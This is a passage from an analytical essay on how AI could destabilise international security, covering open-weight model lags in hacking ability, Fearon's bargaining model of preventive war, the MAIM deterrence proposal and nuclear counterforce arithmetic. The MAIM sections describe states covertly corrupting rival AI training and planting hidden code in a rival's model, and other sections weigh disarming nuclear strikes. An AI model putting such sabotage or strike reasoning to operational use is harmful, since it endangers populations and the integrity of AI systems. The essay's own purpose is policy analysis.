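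Perfect surveillance at home would not remove the danger of a safe first strike, because a government that watches every citizen may still fear its rival. Such surveillance could also make tyranny permanent. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* compares the state to a plastic ruler pressed at both ends, which springs back under light pressure but bends one way or the other and stays bent past a certain force. By analogy, once technology passes some threshold, states either take near-total control or collapse, and both outcomes are hard to reverse. The essay acknowledges that the model leaves out protective technology and people's ability to resist, and the analogy is no evidence that such a threshold exists. Nielsen hopes for surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty and is encouraged that outsiders have rarely helped design surveillance systems, but he has not worked out how to build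 one with those guarantees.

### The pacing problem and the time to adapt

The pacing problem, in which regulators lag behind technology, also affects international security. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

A government that keeps up with new hazards today can fall far behind if they start to appear faster. Suppose it can deal properly with three serious new hazards a year and two appear. If hazards appeared ten times as fast, there would be 20 a year, and it would leave 17 unaddressed. Doubling its capacity would still leave 14. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some measures work against many hazards at once. For example, a backup generator keeps a hospital running whether a storm,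 a hacker or a missile has cut the power.

Societies also get some warning. When a leading company develops a dangerous capability, terrorists and criminals usually can't use an equally capable model without restrictions until some time later. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap the adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to strengthen their defences. She argues that keeping track of the most advanced systems is feasible, because they require enormous computing clusters, but that preventing people from obtaining a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly.

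Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the material has stayed scarce. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute likewise argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

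Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the open release of a capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier so preparation starts sooner. But she writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis.

### How long the buffer lasted in 2026

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of how long a society has to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available. Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, and users can often strip out its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released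 in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warns that these results cannot predict whether open models will match the much larger April 2026 jumps of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The simulated networks lacked active defenders. The testers also did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be shorter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

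The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by a group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI put the average lag in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the fall that AISI measured may not last. All these figures are nonetheless between three and ten months.

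That is enough time for a software company to repair known flaws, but few hospitals could replace their old equipment so quickly. A critic of open release argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026) that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In some cases defenders have hardly any time. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes but before users received them.

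Faster progress could further shorten the time defenders have before open models catch up with the best closed ones. If open models stay a fixed distance behind in ability and the best closed models improve twice as fast, the lag falls from four months to two. If the lag stays at four months, defenders have the same time to prepare for a jump in ability twice as large.

### Nuclear treaties and arsenals in 2026

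The nuclear order was under strain before AI had much effect on it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every five years ended without agreement, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. This was a bad sign, but the treaty remains in force, and the 2015 and 2022 review conferences also failed.

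Several states are building up their forces. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists China's buildup, President Macron's plan for a larger French arsenal, North Korea's continuing missile work and the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome. China also tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, only its third such test since the 1980s. In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan during a conflict lasting only days, a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers.

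The causes are mostly political. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key obstacles to extending New START. It also doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. Part of the difficulty is that if the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can be satisfied only if China has none.

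This is good evidence that governments have little spare capacity for new shocks, but not that AI is already advancing faster than they can respond. Perry World House argues that the pace of AI progress matters less than how fast armed forces can adopt it, and that adoption is slow enough for agreements made now to remain useful for years. This argument, like Fearon's about procurement, applies to military equipment but much less to criminals or terrorists. Perry World House also notes that talks about AI, including its role in nuclear command, have made modest progress on nuclear risk.

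### Strain at home

Rapid automation could also weaken international order by destabilising individual countries. Bernardi and colleagues warn that severe labour market disruption could cause mass dissatisfaction and instability that would be harder to fix later than at the start. They also expect convincing fakes to damage trust in elections and to let public figures dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. The shift of power that worries Nielsen would add to this instability. Shaw and colleagues already regard AI laboratories as powerful actors in international security, so it is unclear what a government can promise other states about systems that a private company controls.

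Polarised legislatures may refuse to ratify treaties. Ratification in the United States needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a ban on nuclear testing by 51 votes to 48, largely along party lines. Perry World House thinks that polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent governments from even negotiating new agreements. Distrust could make it easier to dismiss evidence that a rival has broken a treaty. An unpopular leader might also provoke a foreign quarrel to rally support, though political scientists disagree about how often this happens.

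The evidence for the whole chain, from AI through unrest to international danger, is thin. The warning about jobs is a single sentence in Bernardi and colleagues' paper. The survey of executives described earlier found no large effects on employment, so there has been little chance to observe the consequences. Domestic turmoil also doesn't always make diplomacy fail. The United States signed the NPT in 1968, a year of riots and political assassinations, and its first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, while the Vietnam War still bitterly divided the country.

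### When institutions kept up

Governments have sometimes responded well to dangerous technologies. The table lists how long each response took, and the last column gives the time that would be available if everything happened ten times faster.

| Shock | Response | Time taken | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months | 24 days |
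| Cuban Missile Crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | NPT opened for signature, July 1968 | almost 6 years | 7 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | First limits on strategic arms, May 1972 | 9½ years | about a year |
| Scientists warn that CFC gases threaten the ozone layer, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | 16 months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 12 weeks |

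During the Cold War, the hotline and the test ban came quickly because both leaders had just had a serious fright and wanted them. Despite these agreements, the two superpowers' arsenals kept growing until they reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom notes that by the mid-1960s both sides also had a reasonably secure second strike, largely because of submarines. Some of the stability may therefore have come from engineering rather than diplomacy.

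The Montreal Protocol is the clearer success. Governments first agreed to halve their production of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1990 they strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Their task was easier because a small number of companies made the gases, substitutes were expected soon, and inspectors could count the shipments. The agreement still came 13 years after the first warning, but the ozone layer changed slowly enough for the delay to be tolerable.

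Governments would find AI-enabled weapons harder to count than nuclear weapons. Warhead material is scarce and missile silos are visible from space, but anyone can copy an open model in minutes. Diplomacy may also be too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on the 1963 hotline, even though it was only a communications link and both wanted it. That is longer than the four to seven months by which AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. Software companies can release a fix within days, so they are much better able than diplomats to act within that lag.

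## Power shifts and the incentive for preventive war

Slow diplomacy is most dangerous when one government expects to be much weaker next year than it is today. If AI shifts power between states quickly and unpredictably, as in the third premise, the state losing power might be tempted to start a preventive war. But war harms even the winner, so a government that fears decline would probably look for a settlement first.

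### Why rational states fight

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Either would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to each side, so both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 40. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows that such a division exists under very broad conditions. Even a much weaker state can usually avoid war by accepting a smaller share. Fearon finds only two convincing explanations for why rational governments sometimes fail to reach a deal.

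Private information can keep governments from settling a dispute without war. Each government knows more than its rivals about its own strength and determination, and has reason to exaggerate or hide them to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians thought Japan's army was weak. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. In such cases, governments may be unable to show their strength without running a real risk of war.

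War can also result from a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain bargain to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it and nobody could force it to comply. Preventive war is the main example. A rising state can promise to remain generous once it is stronger, but no court can hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both sides agree on the odds.

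A declining state can have a reason to fight a preventive war even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would not have invaded the United States, but if it had kept Kuwait and gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it could have used its control of oil to demand concessions. A government that fell far behind in AI might similarly fear having to accept unfavorable terms on trade, territory or technology.

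Fearon thought a dispute over something indivisible, such as who sits on a throne, could in principle also cause a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. The rivals could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots for the throne, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers and follows the reasoning of Fearon's model. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a shipping lane. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so the entire stream is worth 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for ever and each side loses 1 once. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

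Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 40 per cent next year and stay there. War next year would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and a rival that can dictate terms by then will offer a peace worth no more than that. To prevent war today, the rival can at most give up all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the declining state does better by attacking. War and peace would be worth the same to it if its chance fell by about 7 percentage points.

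| Fall in the chance of winning next year | War now (cost 1) | Best credible peace (cost 1) | War now (cost 5) | Best credible peace (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 4.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 points | 4 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 points | 4 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |

The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell by 5 points a year for six years, from 50 to 20 per cent, its rival could keep the peace by conceding part of the prize each year, starting with 85 per cent in the first. If the chance fell by the same 30 points in one year, even conceding the whole prize that year would not be enough. This is why an intelligence explosion worries people who are fairly relaxed about China's economic growth.

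The figure of 7 points assumes that the rising state takes everything it can once it is stronger. Powell's condition is more general. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the value of the prize minus what each side could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. If the rising state later settled for only what it could gain by fighting, its rival would get a better peace, and the shift needed to cause war would rise to about 27 points. The incentive for preventive war therefore depends on how much a government expects its rival to demand, as well as on how strong it expects the rival to become.

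If war costs each side 5, as a stand-in for nuclear war, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. The rival can always offer this year's prize, worth 1, so the declining state never gains by fighting, however steep its decline. A cost of 4 is enough to rule out war in this way. Below that, a higher cost makes little difference, raising the decline needed to trigger war only from about 6 points when war is free to 10 points when it costs just under 4. The effect is small because a higher cost deters the declining state from fighting today but also weakens its threat to fight next year, which worsens the peace it can expect.

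The incentive for preventive war depends on the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. A government that thought its survival was at stake might value the prize at 5 a year instead of 1. A war costing 5 would then deter it no more than a war costing 1 did before, and the threshold would again be 7 points. The usual objection is that nobody survives a full nuclear exchange, so no prize could be large enough. That objection is strong if the war is certain to become nuclear, but weaker if leaders think they can keep it small.

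Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The standard illustration assumes that the winner keeps the prize for ever. A missile strike on data centres would destroy chips, but the engineers would still know how to build the model, and the attacker would face the same danger again once its rival rebuilt.

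### Hidden strength and lasting dominance

AI could worsen both of Fearon's problems. Suppose a state discovers a flaw that lets it switch off its rival's air defences. Proving this could win concessions but would also show the rival what to repair, so the state keeps quiet. The rival then enters the next crisis overconfident, as Russia did in 1904. Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a conflict to show that it is stronger than others realise. A state with new AI weapons might pick a fight with a small country partly for that reason.

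Even a government that knew exactly how good its rival's models were could misjudge the balance of power. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in national security, none of whom felt able to predict the effects of AI with confidence. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, stressed the importance of armed forces adopting AI, as Perry World House does. Two countries with the same model could therefore differ greatly in power, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was ahead.

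Better information would reduce such mistakes, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was at first very unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it learned more about them. Likewise, inspectors who confirmed that a rival was six months from superintelligence would remove the uncertainty and might prompt an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster and more open development could make miscalculation less likely, which may be true but would help only with wars that start by mistake.

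The commitment problem is worst if a lead in AI becomes permanent. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes how a country with a small lead could use an intelligence explosion to pull far ahead, interfere with rivals' projects and then achieve industrial and military dominance. Delaney calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the leader would almost certainly get its way. In the illustration, the loser's chance of winning a war would fall to nearly zero and stay there, so it could no longer bargain by threatening to fight.

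Delaney notes that even a dominant state might prefer trade to conquest, since subduing China could distract the United States from its own growth and would put American cities at risk if some Chinese missiles survived. But to rely on that preference, Chinese leaders would have to trust a state that could change its mind at any time. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to the approach of superintelligence and concludes that the risk is significant, mostly because of the commitment problem.

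AGI might also allow states to make binding commitments, an idea Rendall and colleagues mention. Delaney gives a possible example in which the United States gives its AI systems a rule that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a system without that rule. This would address the commitment problem directly. But China would have to be sure that the rule worked and that no secret second system existed, and Washington might refuse to bind itself so tightly.

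### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals can hold each other back without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in imitation of the mutual assured destruction that restrained the superpowers. If one country makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it controls the result or not. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a country that expects this will not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. Their ladder of escalation runs from spying to open hostilities:

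1. Rivals spy on AI developers through their phones, workplace messages and buildings.
2. They covertly damage training so that the finished model disappoints, or make its chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack data centres or nearby power plants with cyberweapons.
4. They bomb those sites.
5. They attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They argue that a state could not protect its project against all this. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. In the illustration's terms, MAIM keeps the declining state's chance of winning from falling, which removes that reason for war.

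The stalemate would have to be maintained. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences because an effective defence would have tempted its owner to strike first, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that data centres won't be fortified. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on how to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and possibly using AI inspectors that could check compliance without revealing trade secrets. They don't intend the stand-off to last for decades.

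Several researchers published critiques of MAIM. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change for it to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, questioned how stable the arrangement would be. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets out the best arguments he could find on each side.

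Much of the criticism concerned differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event, but no one step turns a large AI project into a mortal threat. A country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, leaving its rivals no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied, according to Delaney, that the comparison with nuclear weapons was always loose and that the argument stands without it. Threats can deter without a precise trigger. NATO has no exact rule for when to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. Sabotage that starts small and grows can also show a rival where the limits are.

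This reply addresses the missing red line better than it addresses whether sabotage works. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The United States might move training underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney answers that computing power is concentrated today and that dispersing it would take time, which might let China catch up. He adds that China could plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the US military might then be afraid to use the model.

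MAIM also conflicts with another part of the same strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, but MAIM depends on rival governments being able to break in. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach "level 5" security, because secrecy would leave rivals with few options besides missile strikes. Weaker security has a serious drawback, since the weaknesses that let a careful intelligence agency in may also help criminals.

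Mueller raises another difficulty in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government can try to avert attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rivals. Threats of retaliation work poorly against untraceable sabotage. Protection can also frighten a rival, who may see a newly buried data centre as the start of a bid for dominance.

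### The premises behind the proposal

Delaney reduces MAIM to three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
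| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into dominance | Nuclear deterrence may survive even superintelligence |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | Governments will run great risks to stay sovereign | Fear of escalation, and hope of catching up |
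| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Leaders may see backing down as weakness, or think China is bluffing |

Multiplied together, Delaney's estimates give a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, which is low for something that Hendrycks and colleagues call the default. Delaney presents the estimates as personal judgements and considers a wide range of outcomes possible.

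The same estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which Delaney does not calculate, that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would end with Americans training models in bunkers, not in war. But for every three cases in which the threats lead to restraint, about two would lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers, which is a worrying ratio for a plan meant to keep the peace.

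Delaney thinks China would begin with hacking, and that more severe options are much less likely. The most drastic include firing long-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads at American data centres. The United States apparently could not tell whether the missiles were nuclear until they landed, so the confrontation could escalate. China could also explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, and the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

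Whether MAIM would be desirable is a separate question. Someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built in a hurry may accept some risk of war to slow the race, while someone who thinks nuclear war is the worst outcome may prefer an American monopoly. Both have reason to support research into verification, because countries that could check each other's compliance with an agreement would feel less pressure to attack.

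### Past power shifts

Political scientists have long blamed wars on changes in relative power. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". The best-known modern version of this idea is Thucydides' Trap, named after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. The political scientist Graham Allison found 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

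Critics object that the count depends heavily on how Allison chose and defined the cases. He treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and an established Britain, but German leaders also feared Russia, which was rearming quickly. Both cases that began after 1945, including the Cold War, ended without war between the rivals. Sixteen cases over five centuries are also too few and too varied to support a percentage, so "12 out of 16" is weak evidence of the odds of a war between the United States and China.

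Allison's cases also test a different claim, because they concern one power overtaking another, often over decades, whereas Fearon and Powell predict war when the shift is large compared with the value of a deal. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". That is reassuring about ordinary growth, but an intelligence explosion would cause such shifts, so the historical record would be a poor guide to it.

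A country's first nuclear weapon is a closer parallel, because it brings a sudden increase in power that others can see coming. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and attacks on Iran's programme resumed in 2026. These repeated attacks support Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection, since each one left an enemy with the knowledge to rebuild and a reason to do so.

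None of those targets had nuclear weapons. Governments discussed preventive attacks on great powers too, but held back. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If this pattern holds, a leading AI project would be at greater risk of preventive attack in a country without nuclear weapons than in China or the United States.

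Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites in 1962, but a photograph of a data centre would not show whether the computers inside were answering customers' questions or designing weapons.

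### What leaders believe

Preventive war requires a leader who believes the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes war over it less likely. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials have enough information but suffer from a "visceral belief gap". Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence.

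The same disbelief would also undermine MAIM, because a government that doesn't fear superintelligence will not threaten war to stop it. That disbelief may also not last. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is weak evidence of what he would do, but a cautious Chinese government has to consider that he might mean it.

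The most dangerous case may be a leader who becomes convinced of a coming decline late. In the illustration, the incentive to attack depends on how far the declining state *expects* its chance of winning to fall. A government that grew a little more worried each year would have time to bargain. If a dramatic demonstration persuaded it overnight that it would be helpless within a year, it would face the whole decline at once. Mueller similarly argues that even if an AI-assisted disarming strike against nuclear forces is impossible, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could provoke an attack.

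### Theft and fast followers

If China could still copy American systems within months during an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a lead large enough to make war attractive to either side. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and Delaney lists the hope of catching up among China's reasons not to attack.

But stealing a model does not give a country the computing power to run it at scale. If China has a tenth of its rival's computing power, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model, and so does perhaps a tenth as much automated research. As with open-weight models, a lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. Espionage therefore protects the weaker side best when progress is slow, which is when that side needs protection least.

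### Taiwan

A war over AI may be more likely to begin over Taiwan than over an AI laboratory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and was already at odds with the United States over it before the AI boom. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Delaney notes that once fighting had started there, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

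A war that halted Taiwan's chip production would probably hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, because American export controls already restrict China's supply. If Chinese leaders believed that chips would decide the balance of power, they might see some advantage in stopping production, even though China's economy would suffer too. That would give them a preventive motive to attack Taiwan, though an attack would still risk war with the United States.

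Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. That would limit the damage from a war, but it might also weaken America's reason to defend the island. Chip factories take years to build, and China could do more harm by cutting off Taiwan before they open than after. If Beijing were considering using that leverage, it would have a reason to act early, even if it did not believe in superintelligence and thought only that computing power had become worth fighting for.

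## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state that no longer feared nuclear retaliation could take far greater risks, including over Taiwan. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do the attacker unacceptable damage. A rival would have nuclear primacy if it could make a counterforce attack without suffering retaliation. Strategists call a strike that destroys an entire arsenal a splendid first strike.

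How much damage is unacceptable is a political question, and American thinking about it has long been divided. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said most academic theorists see little point in being able to destroy 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The rival damage-limitation school sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and American policy has long followed this school, partly because of alliances. According to Defense Priorities, an American think tank, Washington threatens to answer a conventional attack on its allies with nuclear weapons, and few would believe that threat if carrying it out meant losing New York to save Berlin. The United States therefore keeps an arsenal accurate enough to make enemies worry about a disarming strike. AI could increase that worry long before a splendid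 first strike became possible.

### What an attacker would have to do

Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that AI threatens retaliation. He lists six things that an attacker must achieve together:

1. **Forestall launch on warning.** The victim may fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, so the attacker needs very fast weapons or a way to disable the warning system.
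2. **Find and destroy the submarines.** The attacker must track all of them in real time and sink them within minutes.
3. **Find and destroy the mobile launchers.** These trucks are easy to destroy but very hard to locate for long enough to hit.
4. **Destroy the silos.** Their positions are known, but only a nearly direct hit will do, and silo missiles can fire faster than any others.
5. **Stop the surviving missiles.** The better the attacker's missile defence, the more weapons the first strike can afford to miss.
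6. **Overcome the nuclear taboo.** Even a perfect strike with Cold War weapons would have killed tens of millions of people through fallout.

Pimpale thinks that cost, more than physics, has kept these tasks out of reach. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, each dollar spent on interceptors would cancel ten dollars of missiles. A state planning a first strike could then afford to defend itself against the missiles that survived the strike.

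### How much cheaper AI could make weapons

Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He bases this on how much of the cost of aerospace equipment goes to intellectual work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration takes another 21 or 22 per cent. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also cost more because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances.

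These figures support a saving of less than tenfold. If AI made all research and administration free, 31 to 51 per cent of the companies' costs would remain, so prices would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from mass production and from cheaper parts, whose prices also include engineering. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor in Pimpale's example down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the reversal he describes would require a hundredfold saving.

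But a rich enough attacker could afford interceptors that cost more than the missiles they stop. A state with ten times its rival's military budget could buy a $10 million interceptor for every $1 million missile. An industrial explosion in one country might therefore threaten its rivals' weapons even if AI cut engineering costs by less than Pimpale expects.

AI is not the only source of the threat, because weapons are also becoming more accurate. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War. By a standard rule of thumb, the chance of destroying a silo depends on

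yield^(2/3) ÷ (average miss distance)²

A missile that misses by 10 metres instead of 100 can destroy the same target with a warhead 1,000 times less powerful. Pimpale argues that such small warheads would cause little fallout and that a counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. The lower death toll weakens the taboo on nuclear use only where the attacker knows the target's exact position. According to Winter-Levy, in most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, which would kill far more people.

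### The arithmetic of survival

Destroying every weapon is much harder than a high success rate against each one suggests. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each target, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of 10 submarines (0.95^10) and a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 mobile launchers (0.95^100). To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each one.

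If a missile shield stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles, and each launcher carries one missile, the chance that a given launcher's missile hits the attacker's country falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance that none of the 100 launchers does is then 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. The shield helps much less against submarines, because a single submarine that the attacker misses might fire a dozen missiles, and at least one would probably get through.

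It is also doubtful that the chances of finding each launcher are independent. A better sensor exposes a whole class of weapons at once, and Pimpale notes that one constellation of radar satellites could search for both submarines and launchers. For example, there might be a 90 per cent chance that a new sensor works well and finds 99.9 per cent of targets, and a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has learned to fool it, so that it finds only about half. The average success rate is still 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all 100 launchers is 81 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if the chances were independent.

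| Chance that no missile hits the attacker's country | 10 submarines, 12 missiles each | 100 launchers, 1 missile each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances, no shield | 60% | 0.6% |
| Independent chances, shield stops 90% of missiles | 69% | 61% |
| One shared sensor, no shield | 89% | 81% |
| One shared sensor, shield stops 90% of missiles | 89% | 89% |

The shared sensor also makes failure far worse. If each launcher's chance of surviving is independent, about five survive on average, and more than ten are very unlikely to. If the defender has fooled the shared sensor, about 49 survive. An attacker would therefore want to know whether the sensor had been fooled, and the dispute over untested strikes is about whether it could find out.

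### Submarines

Seawater blocks almost all radio waves, so radar cannot directly detect a submerged submarine. Navies mostly listen for submarines instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far under water, the ocean distorts it, and growing ship traffic adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, as Winter-Levy points out.

Pimpale hopes to avoid this problem by looking for traces at the surface. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and he says that certain lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The laser figure is optimistic for murky coastal water, where light fades much sooner. Both methods would provide only occasional sightings, so the attacker would need underwater drones to keep track of a submarine.

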